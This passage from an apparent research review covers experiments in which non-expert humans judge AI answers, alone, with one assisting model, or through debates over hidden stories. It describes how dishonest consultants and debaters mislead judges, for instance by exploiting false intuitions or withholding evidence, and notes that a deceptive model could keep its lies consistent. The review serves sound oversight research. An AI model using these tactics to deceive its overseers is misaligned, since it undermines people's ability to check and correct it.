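FindTheFlaws tested models and experts, but no human non-experts. A search found no studies in which human non-experts judge debates on GPQA questions. It also found none in which they get help from a single model on these questions, though that result is more provisional. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and named studies with human judges as future work.

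Carro and colleagues (October 2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges, using 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Most people know nothing about mirror life, but they can understand the claim that it raises safety concerns as soon as someone explains it. Many GPQA questions can't be explained so quickly, and a judge may not understand what the four options mean.

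GPQA Diamond Plus already contains the materials needed for a human experiment. Researchers could show non-experts the correct solution, the deceptive one, or both, and ask them to identify the first wrong step. A control group with the same time and web access, but no model or debaters, would show how well non-experts can do this alone.

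## Non-experts helped by a single model

The simplest help a non-expert can get is a conversation with one model. Nobody argues against the model, so the judge has to notice its mistakes alone. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, in the first experiment to follow Cotra's sandwiching design. Their participants did much better than either the model alone or unaided people. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and ran two new experiments, in which assisted people did no better than the model. The results may differ because the judges in 2022 already had a lot of knowledge that their model lacked.

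### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU is a large collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialised knowledge that most people lack. QuALITY tests reading of long stories, and participants had five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Their main handicap was therefore a lack of expertise on MMLU and incomplete information about the story on QuALITY.

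Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone, without web search. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, and it was far weaker than current models. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation, which left the model with no record of its earlier answers.

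The researchers showed participants the right answer after each question so that they could discover which ways of questioning the model worked. This departs from sandwiching, in which overseers must judge for themselves whether their method is reliable. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback seems to have made little difference.

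The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, group vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, group vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

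In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, rated highest. On MMLU, its prompt also included five solved examples. Individuals who could talk to the model beat this baseline by about 10 points on both test sets. They beat people without the model by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, closing 55% and 63% of the gap to the expert estimates. Those estimates are rough, since the 90% for MMLU is a guess by the test's creators at how a committee of specialists would do, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from groups of readers with no time limit.

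The largest gain in the paper was on QuALITY, where the group vote's accuracy rose 36 points, from 50% to 86%. The vote combines four people's answers and gives more weight to the confident ones, so a single judge would probably gain less.

These figures include only four people per set. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group who did far better alone than the others, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. They couldn't rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Both beat the model, so they weren't non-experts, and excluding them from a sandwiching experiment makes sense. But they were also the only participants whose ability clearly differed, so the published scores can't show whether someone who gets 84% alone gains from a model that gets 66%, or does worse because of its mistakes.

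### How participants questioned the model

One MMLU question asked for the legal term for a deed clause that barred later owners of some farmland from dividing it into lots smaller than two acres. The model first called this a restrictive covenant, which wasn't among the four options. The participant reset the conversation and asked what the options meant. The model defined a negative covenant as a promise not to do certain things and an affirmative covenant as a promise to take a specific action. From those definitions, the participant could see that the ban on small lots was a negative covenant. They then reset the conversation again, gave the model the whole question, and got the same answer, which was correct.

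This participant had a knowledge gap, but a few sentences were enough to close it for this question. The method works only if the definitions are right, and the participant had no other source to check them against. Several habits made it safer:

- Participants asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't colour how they read everything else.
- They asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and reset the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself.
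- They learned to trust the model on facts, and to distrust its arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning.

When a participant spotted an error, the model usually accepted the correction. It also agreed with participants who had misunderstood something, so its agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

On QuALITY, participants could check the model's answers against the story, whereas on MMLU they had only the model's own words and what they remembered. QuALITY participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it. If the model paraphrased instead, they could search for a distinctive word it had used, such as "Jupiter". In one conversation, a participant asked whether a space patrol captain named Dennis ever got mugged, and the model answered yes but then described a battle between spaceships. A careful reader can see that this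 doesn't answer the question and can go back to the story.

Participants' calibration shows the same contrast. Calibration error is the average gap between people's stated confidence and how often they are correct. With the model's help, it fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%.

Even high-confidence answers were sometimes wrong. The group vote gave almost certain confidence to its answers on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. On QuALITY it did so for 89 answers, of which about 11 were wrong. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, because people who knew little about a subject sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

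### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted the messages participants sent. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong. In a replication that the original team ran with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. In the original experiment, accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. On QuALITY, the averages were nearly the same, 4.53 for right answers and 4.54 for wrong ones.

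Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained on MMLU by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others. If careful questioning had produced the gain, we might expect longer conversations to end in better answers. Dividing the questions between themselves and the model would have been little use on QuALITY, because nobody knew the stories in advance, which may be why the pattern is missing there.

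The MMLU pattern has another plausible explanation. People ask more about hard questions and also get them wrong more often, so conversations could be longer before wrong answers even if every message helped. All four participants worked on the same 100 assisted questions, so researchers could partly settle this by using the transcripts to compare long and short conversations about the same question. They can't check directly whether participants already knew the answers, because the unaided questions were different.

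Whether or not participants used it, this kind of deferral can produce a large gain. If a judge knows a share *k* of the answers, and the model's accuracy *m* is the same on those questions as on the rest, the judge scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

which is *k*(1 − *m*) more than the model alone. A judge who knows 30% of the answers gains 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 points, over a model that is right 65% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same judge gains only 1.5 points.

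Deferring to the model could explain the whole MMLU result. If unaided people either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, their score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. Copying the model's direct answers on the other 57% would give 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% that assisted participants scored.

This match suggests that people deferred to the model, but doesn't prove it. Some questions are easy for everybody, so the model was probably more accurate on the questions people knew than on the ones they didn't. In that case, copying the model's answers to the questions they didn't know would have given less than 76% accuracy, and good questioning may have made up the difference.

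It is also unclear which accuracy to use for *m*. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 MMLU questions into 7,336 conversations between people and two models, and found that a model's accuracy when asked directly did not predict how accurate people were after talking to it. For a judge who defers, the relevant accuracy is how often the model is right in conversation with that judge.

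The formula also assumes that judges can tell which answers they know. If they are right on only a share *a* of the questions they decide to answer themselves, their gain over the model becomes *k*(*a* − *m*), which is negative if the model is more accurate than they are on those questions. For example, a judge who feels sure about 30% of the questions and is right on 90% of those gains 7.5 points over a model with 65% accuracy. The same judge loses 1.5 points compared with a model with 95% accuracy. The expertise needed to improve on a model therefore rises as the model gets better.

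The gain can persist if judges have something the model lacks. In a mathematical analysis, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that a perfectly rational team of a person and an AI is at least as accurate as either alone, and strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contains the person's. This guarantee doesn't hold for people who combine the two sources badly, and a more capable AI can make their team less accurate.

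Some recent experiments found gains with fairly accurate models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI system checked facts in the output of language models and was right on 87.7% of 1,918 examples. When the researchers sent its low-confidence cases to people with evidence to consult, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, a net reduction in errors of about 29%. People were more accurate than the AI on the cases they received. The AI's confidence determined which cases they saw, so they didn't have to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

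In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who knew only slightly more than a third of the answers answered 81.7% of questions correctly in teams with AI systems. Always choosing the better AI on the team for each question would have given about 75%, so people did more than pick between AI answers. But only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, and even highly confident people kept their own answer just 38.1% of the time. Some participants may have recognised right answers they couldn't have produced themselves, which would take some knowledge, but less than answering alone.

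### Judges who knew almost none of the answers

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered one two-option question per subject. On the Lojban question, for example, they had to tell a grammatical sentence from a scrambled version of it.

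Participants stated how probable each option seemed, questioned the model, and then gave new probabilities. They couldn't use the web and spent about seven minutes on each question. The instructions explained the methods that had seemed to work in 2022, such as asking for definitions and resetting the conversation.

The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One passage in the extended paper names GPT-4, but the methods section, the appendix and the version published in 2026 all give GPT-3.5. The researchers selected questions so that each participant got three that the model had answered correctly and one that it hadn't. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

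People alone got 55% right, barely better than chance. After talking to the model they got 71%, significantly less than the model's own 75%. The 16-point gain required no expertise, since anyone can copy an answer. As a group, these judges didn't improve on the model's answers, which would have required some expertise.

The non-experts' own knowledge was too unreliable to help much. On questions where they said beforehand that they were doing more than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time. If they had kept their own answers on all of those questions and copied the model on the rest, they would probably have scored below 75%.

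Participants scored four points lower than they would have by copying the model's answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and the researchers counted 72 (about 38%) who answered it correctly, which raised the overall score by about 9 points. But the overall score implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which lowered the score by about 13 points.

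These judges had some ability to spot errors, because they were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they had to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer to do better than accepting every answer.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it. In 40 cases, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. The other 11 included people who had learned nothing useful and people who had apparently misclicked.

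People with almost no subject knowledge caught about a fifth of the model's errors by questioning it well. Recchia and colleagues doubt this would work on better models. A model can repeat a false claim consistently, and a deceptive one could avoid contradictions on purpose.

The researchers also tested participants' general reasoning. Accuracy on the main task was weakly correlated with skill at numbers (*r* = 0.25) and at formal logic (*r* = 0.15), and neither skill predicted accuracy in fuller statistical analyses. Each person answered only four questions, so luck had a large effect on individual scores and could easily have hidden a stronger relationship.

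Half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before they questioned it. This is close to a single round of debate. The participants who read the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the other half, but the difference in improvement between the groups wasn't statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Earlier psychological research had found that considering the opposite view reduces bias, and these participants did move less towards the model's answer after the conversation.

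However, their probabilities were slightly less accurate overall. The other half trusted the model more, which usually led them toward the right answer because the model was right on three quarters of these questions. Reading both sides seems most useful when the model is wrong.

### Letting judges search the web

Seven minutes without outside sources is a harsh test. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in Britain about 20 minutes of web search per question. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants:

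1. stated how probable each of the two options seemed
2. read an answer that GPT-4 had written, in a version from June 2023, and gave new probabilities
3. searched the web without using any AI chatbots, and gave their final probabilities

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants again knew it was right most of the time. Half of them also saw six questions GPT-4 had written that they could look up to check its answer.

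Web search can close some gaps in knowledge more easily than others. One item was to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. A dictionary defines *krixa* as to cry out or howl, so someone who knows no Lojban can make progress in a few minutes.

On an evidence law question, a participant wrongly decided that a statement was admissible because it met several exceptions to the hearsay rule, which limits the use of statements made outside court. The participant had found relevant law, but part of a lawyer's training is learning to decide whether an exception applies to particular facts, which a list of exceptions doesn't teach.

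Participants who saw only GPT-4's answer got 74% right, and those who also saw its suggestions got 73%. Copying GPT-4 without doing any research would have given 75%. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web and never saw an AI answer, got 73%.

The comparison with these ten people is loose. Recchia and colleagues didn't assign them at random, and the ten scores varied so much that the true average for such people could plausibly be eight points above or below the measured one. Two got 90% and 88%, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two got 50% and 58%. Scores in the assisted groups were much closer together. Perhaps the AI's answers moved both weak and strong researchers towards 75%, but ten people are too few to establish that.

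If the 73% is roughly right, web search alone helped these judges about as much as GPT-4 did. People in the chat experiment scored 55% in similar subjects without the web. This suggests that they lacked both training and facts they could have looked up, whereas the non-experts on GPQA stayed near chance even with the web. The 73% and 55% come from different people and questions, so the 18-point difference is only a rough guide to what searching adds.

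### Confirmation bias

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after reading them, which is reasonable when an adviser is usually right. Their confidence rose again after they searched the web, even on questions where GPT-4 was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. They distinguish it from *automation bias*, in which people assume a machine's answer is correct and give too little attention to evidence against it.

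Participants' explanations fit this account. Many took the lack of a clear contradiction as support for the AI. One person, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another checked the points GPT-4 suggested, found that they agreed with its answer, and accepted the answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking those statements may raise confidence without testing the step that is wrong.

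People who search well and interpret what they find correctly should usually become less confident in false answers. The participants became more confident in them, so they may have given too much weight to whatever agreed with GPT-4. This isn't conclusive evidence of bias, though, because GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the easiest sources to find may have been misleading on some of them. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers could help separate these explanations. If they also became more confident in the wrong options as they searched, the sources would be at least part of the cause.

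People who received GPT-4's suggestions trusted it less when it was right, but no less when it was wrong. On the 12 questions it got wrong, specialists judged that an average of 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Picking out the useful ones may itself take some knowledge of the subject.

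Better incentives may have helped a little. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions scored slightly lower than those without (72% versus 74%). For the remaining 39, the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions, and the disadvantage disappeared. The cause isn't clear, because the second group was small and several things changed at once. Even with the bonus, participants became more confident in wrong answers after searching.

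Recchia and colleagues think this bias could affect judges who never see the model's answer. A judge deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals already knows what the model claims, and may expect it to be right because it usually is on other subjects. The researchers therefore suggest that some experiments show judges the model's answer before giving them any other help, to test whether the help can overcome that first impression. They tested only simple kinds of help, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as debate over several rounds.

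### Whether professional experience helped

Recchia and colleagues asked participants in the web-search experiment about their backgrounds, so they could check whether people with relevant experience did better. Of the 116 participants, including the ten who worked without AI, 16 had worked or trained in medicine, 10 had worked or trained in law, and 3 had learned a constructed language. In the assisted groups, none of these backgrounds predicted how much probability people gave to the right answers.

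This is a weak test of whether expertise matters. Few participants had any of the backgrounds, and the analysis didn't match backgrounds to question subjects. It tested for an effect of medical experience across all 48 questions, although only 12 were about surgery. If a medical background raised accuracy on those 12 by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, overall accuracy would rise by only 5 points. The analysis also put medical students and practising surgeons in the same category.

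A fairer test would compare people with and without medical experience on the surgery questions alone, and do the same for law. It would need more specialists than this experiment had. To find the minimum general skills a judge needs, it would also need more people with little education, because 88 of the 107 participants who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree.

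## Debates in which the judge cannot see the text

Unlike a person talking to a single model, the judge in a debate also hears from an opponent who knows just as much and has a reason to point out mistakes. The best-known tests of whether this helps human judges use stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues ran with a five-minute limit. The debaters have the whole story, and the judge either never sees it or has too little time to read it properly.

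Two experiments from 2022 found no benefit from reading opposing arguments. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser or no help. The researchers compared debate with different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to. All of these judges lacked information about the text rather than domain knowledge, so their scores are limited evidence about the effect of expertise.

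### What a verified quotation proves

A judge who hasn't read a story can't check a debater's summary of it. As Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot that makes it right. Debaters in these experiments can therefore quote the story, and the judge can tell which words come from it. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and listed them in story order beside the debate. Khan and colleagues' software looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

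Matching a quotation to the text proves that the words are in the story, but not that they support the debater's answer or that nothing on the next page changes their meaning. In one of the 2022 debates, about an alien ship that has trapped some passengers, both sides quoted the same line, which fits both of their answers. In it, the ship begs a man not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. One writer argued that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers to its masters unharmed, and the other argued that the masters were bounty hunters.

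The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is missing from a story, but a debate can provide evidence of it. If the story did mention them, the opponent would have every reason to quote that passage. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters needed fewer quotations than their consultants because a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

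In their debate on the story "The Cool War," the judge had to weigh quotations that were all genuine. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to Cuban agents because he wants a scapegoat for his own plans or because he wants to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave the dishonest debater a 70% chance of being right.

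The judge then asked both debaters for more context. The honest debater showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and later left it in a stolen car, and that the Cubans complained of being framed. The judge ended the debate 99% confident in the scapegoat answer, which was correct. To reach that answer, the judge had to put the events in order and realise that Pashkov might have lied to the Cubans about his motives. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and that judge didn't find the right one.

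### Arguments for judges who could skim the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a simple form of debate in which neither side replied to the other. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer defended the right answer and another defended the wrong one. Each wrote an argument of at most 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had defended.

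The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could read the question for as long as they liked, but then had only 90 seconds with the story and whatever help came with it. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story. Each worker answered different questions under three conditions:

- the story alone
- the story and both writers' quotations
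- the story, the quotations and both writers' arguments.

Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a later survey, workers who said they read the quotations had been significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

The researchers considered several explanations. A quarter of the surveyed workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but they did no better or worse than the rest. The 90-second time limit might have been too short, but in pilot tests accuracy was almost the same with 60 seconds as with 120, and most workers finished before time ran out. The explanation that led to the next experiment was that neither writer had to answer the other, so a judge might see two plausible arguments and no criticism of either.

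*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, in which new writers responded to each of the original arguments with their own quotations. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the better half of 32 freelancers after a trial, and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges answered once after the opening round and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain.

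After the second round, judges with only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Judges who also had the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. This raised abstentions to about a fifth of judgments and cut errors to a little over 13%, with or without arguments. None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

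Poorly written arguments probably weren't the cause. The researchers rated a sample from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7, with arguments for right answers scoring higher than those for wrong ones. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate might not suit reading comprehension, but left open whether it would help with highly technical questions.

### Debaters who had to defend their claims

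Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges but let them question the debaters. Their 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of practice in Jewish legal argument. Some sessions used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as the debater or consultant, but every judge was human.

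| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who stops immediately at fifty-fifty scores −1. Judges averaged worse than that in every kind of session except debates between people, partly because they were overconfident. Even in debates between people, when judges were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right only 88% of the time.

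Debates between people were about two thirds as long as human consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which is less than a thousand characters for a typical story. The judges clearly weren't succeeding by getting the debaters to copy out the story.

Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is less secure. It is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but with this many sessions the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. A co-author has said that this was the main planned comparison and that the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons. The researchers also introduced consultancy months after the debates began, so judges had more practice with debates. The difference was still significant, but only barely (*p* = 0.049), when the researchers adjusted for which judges took part.

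Most of the difficulty with consultancy came from dishonest consultants. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was a much worse liar, and judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie strongly signals that the consultant is wrong, whereas a judge who catches no lie may still doubt an honest consultant. They also think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at deceiving.

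GPT-4 was a poor debater too. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for people. This may be why its debates were no better than its consultancies. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to their performance.

### Judging skill without subject knowledge

The two best judges in this experiment were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, while the other judges were right in about 79% of theirs. According to a co-author, the two best judges were both on the research team, and accuracy could have reached at least 90% if everyone had judged more carefully.

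None of the judges had read the stories, so knowing more about them can't explain why the two authors did better. They may have been better at following an argument, noticing what a debater had avoided, or deciding when to stop. They had also helped to design the experiment and probably had a good sense of how question writers make a wrong answer tempting. That familiarity is useful for judging QuALITY questions in general, but it isn't knowledge of a particular story.

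Luck may also have contributed. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right, two judges picked in advance would get 36 out of 36 only about once in 500 tries. But these two were noticed because of their scores, and the chance that some pair of judges would have such a streak is much higher. Differences between judges appear smaller in Michael and colleagues' statistical model, where a judge one standard deviation above average is right about 90% of the time and one equally far below average about 79%. Another co-author said that the pair did less well in the other kinds of session.

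The mistakes in human debates also suggest that judging skill matters. There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, and Michael and colleagues often found more than one cause for a mistake. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's. In a third, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could challenge the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would prevent that last mistake without teaching the judge about the subject.

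In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater was partly responsible because they had failed to use important evidence from the story. In consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Judges and debaters met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and some of their advice for consultancy is about how to question someone who may be lying:

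- Ask for evidence against the other answer, because "it's not in the story" is then a less convenient excuse.
- Describe how the other answer could be true, and make the consultant find evidence against that account.
- Pick a quotation and ask for the lines around it, or ask for a part of the story the consultant hasn't mentioned.

A good cross-examiner could use these methods in many subjects, provided they can understand the replies. For example, someone who asks a surgeon for the paragraph after a quotation from a medical paper still has to recognise whether that paragraph undermines the surgeon's claim.

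### Debates between models, with human judges

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model chose the one it rated most persuasive. Debaters had about 100 words per speech.

The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after training and a test. Judges were selected by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers, not by whether the answers were correct. They made 953 decisions on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. As in the earlier experiment, they struggled most with consultants who argued for the wrong answer. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers got 60% right.

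The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain is approximate. That 60% also shows that judges could sometimes guess the right answer from its wording. Khan and colleagues used 89% for people who had read the story, which is a lower bound because they kept only questions that every careful reader answered correctly. Measured against 89%, debate closed 28 of the 29 points between unaided people and readers, or about 97% of the gap. If readers would really get 100%, it closed 70%. The judges did very well against either figure, but only the lower bound suggests that they had caught up with readers.

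Judges also had a fairly good idea of when they were right. In debates they only read, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Combining up to six judges' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether combining answers made up for individual judges' mistakes or for weak performances by the honest debater.

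In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest model had chosen poor evidence, often overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Inattentive judging contributed to 25%. In consultancies, the main problem was again that judges struggled to get evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which contributed to 74% of the errors.

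More persuasive debaters seem to have helped these judges find the truth. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, where they judged 86% to 92% of the debates they only read correctly. But results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, even though Claude 2.1 had been much more persuasive in tests with model judges. Each experiment also used different questions. The human evidence therefore supports a difference between strong and weak debaters, but not a steady rise in accuracy as persuasiveness increases.

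Persuasiveness had a different effect in consultancy, where weaker models were worse at misleading judges, so judges' accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest consultants. A more persuasive adviser can do more harm when nobody is there to object, whereas in a debate the honest side also becomes more persuasive.

### Why the later debates helped

The most certain difference between the 2022 experiments and the later ones is what the researchers compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments helped people who already had quotations chosen by both sides. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, unaided people had no quotations. Michael and colleagues' consultancies included more quotations per round than their debates, but a single adviser chose them.

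All the results could therefore be correct if much of the benefit of debate comes from seeing the best evidence for both answers. The quotations in 2022 already gave judges that evidence and made them more accurate. Neither later team tested whether quotations with arguments helped human judges more than quotations alone. When Khan and colleagues tested this with a model as judge, the model was more accurate with quotations alone. In the debate about "The Cool War", the order of the quotations mattered, which suggests that explanations can sometimes help people, but one debate can't show how often this happens.

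Michael and colleagues offered several explanations, all conjectures. One is that the earlier judges could skim the story and so had less reason to pay attention to the debaters. Those judges also had less room to improve. In the two-turn experiment, people who had the story and quotations but had not yet seen any argument were right on about 81% of the questions they chose to answer. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges started at 60% accuracy.

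Another conjecture is that debate works better when judges can ask questions. In Michael and colleagues' pilot tests, debates without questions left judges confused about basic points. But Khan and colleagues later found the same accuracy whether people questioned the debaters or only read the finished debate. So questions can't be essential to the success of debate in this setting. They may matter less when debaters already address the judge's likely doubts.

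The length of a debate may also matter. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debaters never knew which round would be the last, so any lie might face another challenge. The researchers thought this would keep debaters more honest than a fixed exchange with a single rebuttal. Khan and colleagues nevertheless got high accuracy with a fixed three rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is also evidence against a large effect of length, since its model judge was about as accurate after one turn as after two.

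The evidence that debaters' skill matters is better, since weaker models gave worse results. But the skill gap between the 2022 writers and the later debaters is hard to measure, because the writers were professionals and their arguments got good ratings. Debating live, which requires responding to an opponent and a judge, may take different skills from writing one persuasive paragraph.

Judge training is the least tested explanation. Michael and colleagues' judges had competitive debate experience or were on the research team, and they learned the right answer after each session. Khan and colleagues trained their 30 judges and then dropped nine. Selecting good judges can't be enough alone, because Parrish and colleagues kept only the better half of their judges in their two-turn experiment and still found no benefit from arguments.

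These studies changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. A direct test would hide the story from all the judges and give them the same quotations from both sides, but let only half of them read the arguments. Researchers could then repeat the test with untrained judges to measure the effect of training.

### What hidden stories can show about expertise

The later experiments show that people can often judge a question correctly after seeing only a small part of the text that answers it, if two informed opponents choose that part well. This is useful for supervising AI, since a model may have read thousands of documents that its supervisor has no time to read. If judges had failed even in this setting, that would have been a bad sign for debate.

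But the judges could understand any passage that a debater showed them. To decide why Pashkov sold the guns, a judge needs to know that spies lie, what a scapegoat is, and why an invoice in a stolen car would incriminate somebody, all of which the judges already knew.

Suppose the debaters have a chemistry paper instead, and disagree about which of two molecules a reaction produces. One quotes a sentence saying the reaction proceeds with inversion of configuration, and the software confirms that the sentence is in the paper. A chemist knows that the phrase describes a change in the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement and can work out which product it implies. A judge who has never studied chemistry can't tell which side the sentence supports, and has to rely on the debaters' explanations, one of which is false.

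For that judge, the verified quotation is hardly better than an unsupported claim. The honest debater can quote a textbook to explain the term, but the explanation may contain other terms the judge doesn't know, and the dishonest debater can dispute how it applies to this reaction. Some expert knowledge may not be quotable. Michael and colleagues mention intuitions that experts develop from many examples and may be unable to explain briefly. Khan and colleagues raise a similar problem for models, which may have information from training that they can't trace to any source.

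If quotations account for much of the benefit in these experiments, the benefit depends on the judge's ability to evaluate them, which a judge with a knowledge gap lacks. The judges here already had the knowledge they needed, so their 88% accuracy on hidden stories doesn't show that a judge can do without subject knowledge.

The experiments can't show the minimum general skill a judge needs either. The later judges were university debaters, researchers or people who had passed a selection test, and all of them could read a story and follow an argument about it. The differences among them suggest that careful judging adds several points of accuracy. To find the skill level below which debate stops helping, researchers would also have to include people who read poorly or struggle to follow an argument, whom Khan and colleagues' selection test would probably have excluded.

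## Debates in which the judge lacks the subject knowledge

In three further projects, people judged debates about computer code, COVID-19 and little-known science, though they lacked the training or the facts to answer the questions themselves. Debate raised their accuracy on COVID-19 and science by 7 to 16 percentage points, but never above 70%. Judges of debates about stories they could not read reached 84% to 88%.

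These experiments can't establish that missing subject knowledge caused the difference. Most of the COVID-19 and science questions depended on a fact that somebody could explain in a sentence or two. Only the code questions involved concepts that take training to learn, and the models defended wrong answers about code so badly that these questions hardly tested the judges.

### Non-programmers judging code

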